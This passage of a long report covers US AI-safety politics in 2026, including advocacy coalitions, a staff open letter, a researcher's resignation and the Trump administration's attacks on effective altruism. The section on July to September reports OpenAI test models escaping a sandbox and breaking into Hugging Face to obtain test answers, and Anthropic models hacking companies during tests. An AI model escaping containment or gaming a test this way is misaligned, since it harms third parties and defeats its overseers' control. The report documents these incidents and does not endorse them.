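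The 2025 vote against the state-law moratorium partly supports McCoy, since safety groups won it as part of a broad coalition. But everyone in it wanted the moratorium defeated. Leicht worries about what happens when allies want different laws and the larger ones get to choose, and nobody had yet tested that in Congress.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) was already trying the broad approach. In March it published principles that groups on the left and right had agreed on, and reported that 83% of Americans accepted the most popular one, "Humanity must remain in control of AI". Few people would object to that statement, so the figure shows very little about which laws Americans would support. The institute also set aside up to $8 million for advertisements in five states.

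Early on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had reportedly written online about the risk of extinction from AI, and had posted 34 messages over about two years on a public chat server run by PauseAI. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", and others in the AI safety community also quickly condemned it. Many strangers on social media cheered the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the industry figures who blamed "doomers" for incendiary language.

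Transformer argued that the attack showed the need for organising, because frightened people who have a union, a campaign or a town meeting to go to have something to do besides violence. It added that decades of alarming climate activism had led to fewer attacks on oil executives than one might expect. This is plausible, but we can't tell from one arrest whether a bigger movement would have calmed the suspect or given him more to be angry about. Some safety groups were clearly worried about inflammatory language before the attack. The Center for AI Safety had parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

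### Humans First

Humans First was the most ambitious attempt to bring Trump's supporters into such a movement. It calls itself nonpartisan and includes progressive and conservative activists, but by May it was best known for its allies on the right. In its main campaign early in 2026, it asked politicians to refuse money from the big AI companies and their investors.

In March Sacks, then still the White House adviser on AI, shared an essay by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel that called the group a front for effective altruists, and described it as "a censorship power play". Elon Musk echoed the criticism, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Schachtel argued in another attack, *Astroturf and EA Dollars* in The Dossier, that conservatives were being recruited to support safety rules that institutions with no meaningful conservative representation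 would write and enforce.

Geoffrey Miller, a conservative effective altruist who belongs to Humans First, was furious. He had already argued against superintelligence at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, and the essay made it hard to imagine that someone like him existed. He wrote on the EA Forum that EAs should "fight back harder against senior federal officials smearing our movement". He had no time to write a rebuttal that week, but offered to promote other people's.

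The replies were milder than he was. One person thought it would help to show how much effective altruists disagree, since some want to pause AI and others want to speed parts of it up. Another expected the best defences to come from fair-minded people outside the movement, such as Dean Ball, and advised members to behave with dignity and let more outsiders get to know them. Somebody suggested a documentary. All of this would take years, while Sacks could reach a large audience in an afternoon. But an angry public campaign by effective altruists to defend Humans First would have looked a lot like proof of Schachtel's claim.

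That claim was partly right. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* also traced the group's origins to effective altruists, who had reasoned that conservative messengers would get the best hearing in a Republican Washington. Leicht had predicted in 2025 that officials would notice such tactics. But a group started for tactical reasons can still attract sincere members. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon had little to gain by pretending to agree with effective altruists, and he was among more than 60 Trump loyalists who signed a Humans First letter on 18 May asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful new models before release.

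Trump gave the letter's signers much less than they asked for. Three days after the letter, he postponed his order, and the version he signed in June ruled out mandatory approval. If the reports about the phone calls are right, a few people who spoke to Trump by phone influenced him more than a public letter from 60 of his best-known supporters.

Over the summer Humans First began campaigning against data centres and called a "National Day of Protest". Local opponents of construction joined in places such as Union County, New Jersey. The group's chair, Amy Kremer, had helped to organise the Washington rally on 6 January 2021 that preceded the attack on the Capitol. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, some progressives who wanted to protest in Union County wrote to a local organiser beforehand, worried that marching with Humans First would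 lend support to white nationalism, ICE and war.

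## Staff warnings and public calls for a slowdown, July to September 2026

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped a sealed environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face had reported the break-in five days earlier without knowing who was behind it.

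The Mythos and Fable affairs mostly concerned what human hackers might do with a powerful model. Nobody had told the models to break into Hugging Face, so that incident looked much more like the loss of control that safety advocates had warned about for years. The resemblance was imperfect, because OpenAI had deliberately run the test without some of its usual safeguards, and it described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, which is very different from seeking power. But even Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic admitted that its models had hacked three companies during tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected to the internet.

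### Bills that were already written

Congress seemed to react at once to OpenAI's disclosure. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill on testing and incident reports that day. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown in an emergency. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced their FRONTIER Act the same day as the Kill Switch Act. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and replace differing state rules with one national standard, according to Obernolte's office.

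Lieu and Moran cited the break-in as a reason for their bill, but their draft was dated 13 July. *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) pointed out that this was three days before Hugging Face reported the break-in. Obernolte and Trahan had been circulating a discussion draft since June. The incident therefore made these bills urgent but did not inspire them. Jason Green-Lowe had argued for years that advocates should have legislation ready for the next political opportunity, as these sponsors did.

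Several safety groups endorsed the bipartisan Kill Switch Act in the announcement from Lieu's office (2026), *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who now runs the AI Policy Network, argued that cars can go fast because they have brakes. Connor Leahy of ControlAI called the bill a great step but said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction.

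### The employees' letter

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. Society might need more time, they said, but competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

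The signatories wanted the means to slow down later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Stanford Review, which accuses effective altruists of orchestrating the summer's events, wrongly describes the letter as a call for a slowdown. It also reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the letter.

Press reports give different numbers of signatories because people kept signing. A copy that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day lists 1,134, of whom 267 were anonymous. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Dean Ball, who joined OpenAI after drafting Trump's AI Action Plan. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count from the first evening, when about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and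 2% of Google's AI staff had signed. The letter is therefore better evidence of what senior people were willing to say than of what a typical employee believed.

Earlier staff protests were smaller and were directed at the companies rather than the government. In 2024, The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of three laboratories, six of them anonymous, had signed a letter asking the companies to let staff criticise them. In 2026, more than a thousand people, most of them using their own names, asked the government to act, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

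They still showed an insider's caution, though. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz admired the drafting because "pacing" sounded milder than a pause and the letter never mentioned extinction, so people who doubted the worst predictions could sign it. He thought a phrase about building on work already under way was meant to appeal to the White House, since it presented the request as a continuation of the administration's own policy.

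Nate Soares of MIRI went through the letter clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He thought experts disagreed about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, somebody would close it, and the engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the shorter commutes. He also disliked the phrase "emerging risks", because readers would think of models breaking into other companies, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. He was still glad the letter existed. Mowshowitz preferred Soares's blunter wording but thought that asking for the option to "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures.

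Because of the compromise, a senator who read only the letter would learn that AI might get out of control, but not that some of the people building it expected this to kill everyone.

Readers of Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether such letters influence officials. One, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said the letters are very useful because officials know they can't judge the subject themselves and need a credible public signal as cover. Another compared the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little say in what politicians did with them. This reader also doubted that the administration would cede decisions about a military technology to an international body. In a later assessment, the Institute for Progress found evidence that companies were quickly getting closer to automating AI research. It was much less sure how much this would speed up progress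 or how dangerous it would be, but still favoured some preparation.

Four days before the staff letter, a group of companies urged the government in a separate letter not to limit open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The group grew to 235 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, and OpenAI later signed the letter as well.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on 8 September (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but had told him privately that they were afraid. A participant in the 2023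 dialogue with Oliver Habryka had made much the same admission about how insiders talked about AI.

This time, current Anthropic employees agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also backed Coxon, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Pachocki, at OpenAI, had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

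Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his shares in Anthropic would have vested. That makes it hard to believe his warning was marketing, as sceptics often say of such warnings. Mowshowitz added that AI companies discourage their staff from discussing extinction, mostly through workplace culture and sometimes by withholding permission, and that they would hardly do so if they were using fear of it to sell their products. He said Anthropic's staff are among the most restricted. Hubinger and Marks were therefore still exceptions, and most of the people who gave interviews on the subject had already left their jobs.

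Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a very similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) attributes much of the difference to timing, because most Americans had turned against data centres that spring and were ready to hear something bad about AI. He also suggests that once a claim starts to spread, people may believe it because they keep hearing it, or repeat it because others have. True and false claims can both spread this way, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right.

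### Amodei calls for slower progress

Four days after Coxon resigned, his former chief executive, Amodei (2026), went further than the July letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His two reasons were the speed of AI progress since the summer and the Hugging Face break-in.

Amodei's plan had three steps, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access to its systems as employees, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on AI progress, with governments involved where necessary. The last and hardest step was coordination with authoritarian governments. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's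 call to slow frontier development* reported that Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards "the right path forward". Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but thought research itself was unlikely to slow down and that companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was ahead and about to go public. A company in that position might gain from an agreement that kept its rivals from catching up, even if its chief executive was sincere. Rivals who agree to hold back their products may also be breaking competition law. When AI companies suggested waiving some antitrust rules, Senator Ted Cruz opposed the idea at a hearing,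 although he had called the risk "scary as hell" after Coxon's resignation.

### Lawmakers ask for meetings

Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After Coxon resigned, he went to Washington for a planned meeting with one representative, and other members kept dropping in, about six in all. They asked him how much time was left and what they should do, and he had the impression they were asking for the first time. Mowshowitz, who quotes Soares's account from the magazine Intelligencer, says meetings became easier to get, especially with Democrats.

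A Senate subcommittee also held a hearing on rogue AI agents. The witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress runs out of control. An enthusiastic viewer whose notes Mowshowitz published said that all the senators clearly already knew a lot about the Hugging Face break-in, and that all of them wanted new laws and stricter liability for developers. One senator asked whether Congress should simply make it illegal for AI to build better AI. The viewer thought the senators took that danger seriously, though not necessarily to the point of discussing extinction.

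All this counts against the belief that blunt warnings make lawmakers unwilling to listen. Lawmakers sought out Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, even though he was demanding a worldwide halt. But he had been just as blunt when they ignored him, and since then an AI had broken into another company and a researcher's resignation had gone viral. His bluntness may have helped mainly by making him the obvious person to ask.

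Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, is a better example of persuasion. Later that month he introduced a bill with Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. Mowshowitz says that reading the book convinced Casar of the danger and so prepared him to react to the break-in and the resignation. Casar is one of 535 members of Congress, and nobody has counted the offices that the same message put off.

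The new access was also mostly to Congress, where House Speaker Mike Johnson did not want to take up the issue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning*. An invitation from six representatives did not help with the few White House officials who decided policy. Charbel-Raphael's warning about bad meetings had been about officials like them.

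### What the September polls measured

Advocates could also cite new polls. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said it was not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate", and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. People can hold both views without believing that AI will escape human control.

The other 64% came from David Shor, a Democratic pollster, and was the share of voters who thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". This question is closer to the safety community's main concern, but with the words "somewhat likely" and "could", the 64% can include people who think the danger is remote. In the same results, 80% thought AI was likely to cause widespread job losses within five to ten years. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after the pollsters had reminded them of the risk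 from China.

Those answers don't show how much voters care about AI, which pollsters call its salience. Shor found that AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, but it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Politicians campaign on crime, which ranked about the same, so a middling rank does not stop them from campaigning on an issue.

In another national poll, nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. That figure combined people who wanted somewhat slower progress with people who wanted none, and the two groups would support very different laws. Mowshowitz, who strongly favored government action, doubted that the public was as hostile to AI as the headline numbers suggested, because most people still gave the issue little weight. He expected a political upheaval if that ever changed.

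### The risk of relying on a burst of attention

A week of intense interest can fade within weeks, especially if much of it came from people repeating one another. Lichtenberg warned that such a cascade can make agreement look much wider than it is. The Stanford Review counted 27 members of Congress who reposted Coxon's thread, but reposting it did not commit them to vote a particular way. Several bills were ready, unlike in spring 2023, but the Center for AI Policy was no longer there to lobby for them.

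The letter had the same weakness. Its signatories asked for tools that would take years of diplomacy and technical work to build, though some of them thought AI might start rapidly improving itself within two years. Mowshowitz wanted employees to keep organising without delay, because their employers were trying to automate their jobs and he expected them to lose leverage over time.

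## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism, September 2026

President Trump rejected an AI slowdown the day after Amodei called for one. In Ireland on 13 September, he described people who wanted one as a negative force, as Stan (2026) reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. He also called their demands "treasonous", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. Within two weeks, his officials and allies were blaming warnings about AI on effective altruism, which few people outside the technology world knew much about.

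### What Trump and his officials said

On 14 September Trump wrote nine posts on Truth Social, several of them about AI. In the longest, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and likened it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. RedState's *Trump* (2026) reprinted another post, in which he wrote that the same people had earlier spread alarm about climate change, and that "soon you'll find out they're working for people" who did not have America's best interests in mind. He did not name those people.

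According to The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026), Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and named Amodei in boasting that his administration had stopped "Dario (Anthropic!)" from doing bad or potentially bad things. That boast fits badly with the hoax theory. Three months earlier, Trump had told Lutnick to make Anthropic take two models offline, which Lutnick did, because officials thought the models were dangerous.

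House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that Trump meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". But Trump had also included "all other things bad" in what he called a hoax.

None of these posts mentioned EA, but by 15 September a Defense Department account had posted a picture of Trump saluting with the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The White House reposted it (Johnston 2026, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*). Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Amodei over Claude the previous winter, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Nolan and Forlini quote Hegseth's complaint about EA's "sanctimonious rhetoric" alongside these remarks, but he wrote it in February, when he declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

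David Sacks, by then co-chair of Trump's council of science and technology advisers, revived his 2025 phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Formosa Deportiva's *As White House shields the AI gold rush*, he told a Politico summit that the warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI were political theatre that advocacy groups and the press had manufactured, and that existing laws were largely sufficient. Vice President Vance supported Trump but wasn't entirely at ease with AI. Around the same time, he said on a Christian podcast that some uses of it had a "weird spiritual dark energy".

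### The memo

*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Parts of the press were doing the same. The New York Post linked EA to Amodei and others who wanted a slowdown. *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (Mother Jones, 2026) describes that story as a strange turn in the debate. The Post also called the movement a "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel".

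A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) revealed a memo circulating in the White House. Its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there, though news reports have since called it a White House memo. The adviser wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put foreigners before citizens, "shrimp over families", hypothetical future people before the living, and possible machine minds before Americans. The memo also covered abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried.

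Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", the adviser named Amodei, his sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, as people close to the movement's foundations. The adviser did not directly connect Amodei with the views on shrimp or abortion. People close to Trump told Curi and Caputo that Amodei was an easy target because of his politics and his warnings, and the midterm elections were approaching. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because, one of them said, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

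The campaign therefore had at least three sources: Trump's own posts, a Pentagon account and an adviser outside government. The White House clearly approved of the slogan, since it reposted the slogan itself. But officials could have reached the same theme by copying one another. The memo appeared more than a week after the slogan, so it can't have been the original plan unless people had seen it much earlier.

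### Losing to China and harming the economy

The insults reflected objections that many people outside the administration share. Scribner reports that officials thought the outlook associated with EA would put America at risk of falling behind China. Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He added that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to hinder AI, but did not say where.

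This is a serious problem for the middle step of Amodei's plan, in which companies in democratic countries would limit their progress before any agreement with Beijing. If Chinese developers carried on at full speed, the American lead would shrink in the meantime. It is less of a problem for the July letter, whose signatories asked for international arrangements because no country would want to slow down alone. Trump had also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, which probably narrowed the American lead somewhat.

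Trump returned most often to the economic objection. He called AI and data centres "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" and told critics not to kill the "Golden Goose". Nolan and Forlini describe a more specific fear, that a slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI shares had lifted. Anyone with savings in those shares would lose money immediately, in exchange for a lower chance of a disaster that might never have happened. A real slowdown would presumably cost far more than the audits and security rules that Green-Lowe's group had proposed.

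Trump had money at stake. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that his 2026 financial disclosures show millions of dollars of share purchases in companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make it wrong.

He meant his question about executives who ask for regulation to show that something suspicious was going on. He may have been right, since an agreement to slow down could protect whichever company was ahead, as Karpf had pointed out. But executives might also ask for rules that could ruin them because they are frightened of what they are building.

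RedState's commentator also argued that doomsayers on any issue are generally wrong, and Johnson similarly said "we've all seen this movie before". Past false alarms are a fair reason to be sceptical of a new warning, but a weaker one when the people giving it include the engineers who build the systems, and when those systems have recently broken into other companies.

### Donors and values

Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* presents funding from Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn as a way for a small group with radical beliefs to acquire influence. Their money has paid for many of the researchers, fellows and think tanks that officials consult about AI. Neither man was elected, so voters who object can't remove them, and may not know who funded the expert advising their senator. For example, Moskovitz and his wife, the couple behind Good Ventures, supplied much of the Horizon fellowship's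 money, so this worry has some basis whatever one thinks of the fellows.

Hostility to rich patrons also came from the left. In October an essay in The New Republic argued that EA could justify concentrating wealth and power in the hands of people who consider themselves an elite, but acknowledged that ordinary members often fund worthy projects. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that EA's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

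The most personal objection was to EA's values. The Dossier article accused members of putting "utility" above duties to family, God, country and truth. DataRepublican, a conservative writer who was mapping the movement's network, said members valued lives equally regardless of place or time and did not always put humans first. As evidence, DataRepublican cited work by Rethink Priorities, the organisation behind the EA Survey, in which three chickens or 32 shrimp have the same "moral weight" as one person. DataRepublican acknowledged that the researchers warn against treating these figures as absolute measures of worth.

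Many effective altruists believe that distance doesn't reduce a person's claim to help, and some give great weight to future people or animals. Someone who thinks a parent should put their own children first, or a president their own citizens, really disagrees with them, and better publicity won't change that. But people can worry about AI without holding any of these beliefs. When Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, he was talking about people alive now, including American families.

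DataRepublican argued that effective altruists need only show that the chance of extinction isn't zero, because any tiny chance multiplied by an enormous loss outweighs everything else. Some longtermist arguments do have that form. But the median estimate at the February summit on existential risk was 25%, and people who believe that number can justify their concern without counting trillions of future lives.

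DataRepublican's better argument was that nobody can calculate the distant future, and that people who claim to have done so have often used the result to justify coercion. This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of doom, and also a reason to distrust anyone who is certain that AI is safe. DataRepublican conceded that conservatives might reason similarly about gain-of-function research, refusing even a 1% risk that a dangerous virus escapes from a laboratory.

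The Dossier article's example of deceit is Liron Shapira, a YouTube host who registered as a Republican to help make concern about extinction bipartisan. The example is odd because Shapira publicly announced his reason, but it does show how easily the tactical outreach that Leicht criticised in 2025 can look like manipulation.

### Did effective altruists plan the summer's events?

The Stanford Review made the most detailed case that EA groups had organised the warnings. It linked Guidelight and Encode, the two nonprofits that helped with the July employees' letter, to the movement. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had held an EA Forum account since 2015 and had been a director at Longview Philanthropy. Encode had received money from two organisations with ties to Tallinn.

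They then looked at METR and Redwood Research, two safety research groups that had published a 91-page independent report on the Hugging Face break-in on 26 August. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had started an EA society at Exeter University. Coefficient Giving is among Redwood's largest donors. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, used to work at Coefficient Giving and is married to Paul Christiano, who later led safety work at the AI Safety Institute.

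The most suggestive evidence concerns Jacob Coxon's resignation. According to the Review, The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes, including those of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, and Daniel Kokotajlo.

If these details are right, Coxon arranged his announcement with the press, and a few advocates probably knew about it beforehand. Many people who resign in protest do the same. The Review went much further and described a premeditated effort that used the break-in, the letter and the resignation to win public support for a slowdown. It published no messages, payments or testimony showing that the same people had planned all three.

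Several events also count against such a plan. The Review says that Representative Ted Lieu drafted his Kill Switch Act in direct response to the break-in, but he drafted it before the break-in was first publicly reported. Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the break-in themselves, although they had the most to lose from the story. Such a plan would have required Amodei to help arrange the resignation of an employee who accused his company of gambling with people's lives. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, but earlier in the year he had echoed claims that Humans First was an EA front.

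Shared funding is weak evidence of coordination in a field with so few funders. If one foundation pays for a large share of AI safety work, almost any two groups will have a donor in common, whether or not they have ever spoken. EA Forum accounts are weak evidence too, since thousands of people have one. Still, these ties mean that METR, Redwood and the letter's organisers are less independent of one another than a casual reader might assume, so their agreement should count for somewhat less.

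DataRepublican suggested a motive, arguing that effective altruists would consider it necessary to stop AI development by any means. But a motive doesn't prove that anyone carried out a plan, and many effective altruists don't want to stop AI development. DataRepublican also suspected an attempt to capture regulation before the AI companies sold shares to the public. That suspicion would apply more to the companies than to the researchers criticising them.

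### Did industry organise the backlash?

Tyler Johnston made a similar accusation against the other side. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, and sorted the posts from dozens of these accounts by nine lines of attack, such as calling EA a "doomer cult", connecting AI safety with the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine became much more common after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts belonged to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or industry-backed political groups, including Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. He concluded that the charge of running a well-funded messaging campaign "fits the accusers just as much".

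Some of the ties he describes are close. Taylor Budowich, who founded the Innovation Council, had been a deputy chief of staff in Trump's White House. Budowich started a $100 million campaign to promote the administration's AI agenda during the midterms, according to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian-language account of reporting by Wired, describes a social media campaign by Build American AI, a nonprofit connected with Leading the Future. Marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's technological progress as a threat. OpenAI and Palantir denied funding the groups.

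Payments to influencers are stronger evidence than a shared donor, but these payments were for videos about China and don't show that anyone paid for the September attacks on EA. Johnston's method has the same weakness as the Stanford Review's. He looked for accounts that were promoting the backlash, so he was bound to find them promoting it. One would expect a sudden rise after a thread with more than 170 million views whether the posters were angry individuals or part of a campaign. He found several heavy posters with no known industry ties, including some on the left who considered safety fears industry hype.

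The supposed partners had not always got on, either. When Leading the Future started in 2025, a White House official warned its donors to "think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world", according to NBC News' *'Slap in the face'*. They may have reconciled since. On the present evidence, both sides had wealthy backers, overlapping networks and people who took opportunities as they arose, and neither investigator demonstrated a single coordinated plan. But only one side included the government, which could use official accounts to attack a private movement and had already punished a company associated with it.

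### How effective altruists responded

The Centre for Effective Altruism decided to explain the movement more openly. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that EA's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them", and that the scrutiny was a chance to open up because people had become curious. This was a sensible choice, since the organisation could hardly avoid attention, but it was poorly placed to make the case quickly because it had already cut back its plan for a network of public spokespeople.

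Robinson also said it would be "false to say EA is AI safety". AI was getting the most emphasis, but global health and development had received much more money for many years. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, still thought it was good that EA had no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". In an October post on the EA Forum, one writer described getting so much attention as "pretty surreal" but was grateful that the ideas had caught on.

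Peter Singer responded more angrily in a Project Syndicate column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. He recalled that he had first taken the Pentagon's post for satire, and wondered how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness. In his October essay, Singer contrasted cuts to American foreign aid with an estimate that donations through GiveWell would save more than 340,000 lives. He said he was "not an AI doomer", but argued that the summer's hacks had vindicated the people who had warned a decade earlier that AI might not do what its makers wanted.

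Singer's essay is a good answer to anyone who thinks effective altruists are frauds or fanatics. It doesn't address competition with China or the influence of donors, and readers who think charity begins at home may find the 340,000 lives irrelevant. Its attacks on Trump over aid and tax cuts probably did little to persuade the Republicans whose support safety advocates needed.

Abi Olvera, a former diplomat and long-standing member of the effective altruism movement, wanted its quieter majority to get more attention. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) listed the movement's achievements, such as paying for the final trial of a malaria vaccine and backing early campaigns to build more housing. She described people who think AI is more than 50% likely to wipe out humanity as a loud minority. Most of the safety researchers she knew, she said, worked on narrow problems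 like chips and cybersecurity, and many would rather not be called "AI safety".

After many conversations, she also thought that more of the loud minority saw a smaller chance of extinction but conveyed certainty to spur people into action. Coxon had said nearly the opposite about executives and senior researchers, that they sounded calm in public but were frightened in private. Both could be right about different people, and both relied on private conversations that nobody else can check. An official who heard both would have good reason to wonder whether anyone in the field says what they believe.

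Anthropic's leaders were already distancing themselves from the effective altruist label before the campaign. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not "identify with that terminology", and her brother has repeatedly denied being a member. These denials may well be sincere, as many people accept some of EA's ideas without joining anything. But they did not protect him, because critics could use his connections to present any denial as an attempt to hide something. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* points out that Karnofsky was his roommate before becoming his brother-in-law, and that Bankman-Fried was an early investor in Anthropic.

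### Whether the campaign worked

The attacks don't appear to have reassured the public about AI. Nolan and Forlini report that hostility to AI seemed to grow after the attacks began, and cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. David Shor's poll from earlier in the month found a similar figure, 64%, but worded the question differently, so comparing the two doesn't show whether opinion changed. Coxon's thread and the news about hacking were also influencing people then. In another poll, published two days after Trump's posts, 57% said he had handled AI poorly, seven points more than in March. Most of that change must have come before the campaign.

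There is less evidence about opinions of EA itself. Singer cited an Economist finding that most people who were familiar with the movement's tenets supported it. But those people are unlikely to be typical, and someone who first heard of EA from a presidential ally in September may have formed a very different impression. Robinson said the movement was "on an up" and pointed to attendance at its New York conference in mid-October. The attendance suggests the campaign did not frighten off committed members, though they would be expected to stay.

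The campaign may have mattered more to potential allies. Concern about AI had been growing in both parties, and Nolan and Forlini report fears that the attacks would break up the common ground forming over regulation. A Republican senator could still support testing or incident reports, but now had to consider whether colleagues would call it an EA project. Nobody has published a count of politicians or donors who withdrew for that reason. Olvera noticed that much of the movement was staying silent, perhaps out of fear, a wish to preserve access, or a feeling among people working on malaria that an argument about AI had little to do with their work.

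## The White House Accord and the exclusion of safety nonprofits, September and October 2026

Three days after the memo mocking effective altruism and Dario Amodei became public, President Trump had Amodei to dinner at the White House. Two days later, Amodei and five other technology executives signed an accord with Trump that included outside checks on AI companies, something safety advocates had wanted for years. Meanwhile, Trump's allies were arguing that safety nonprofits should not do the checking.

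### Amodei's dinner with Trump

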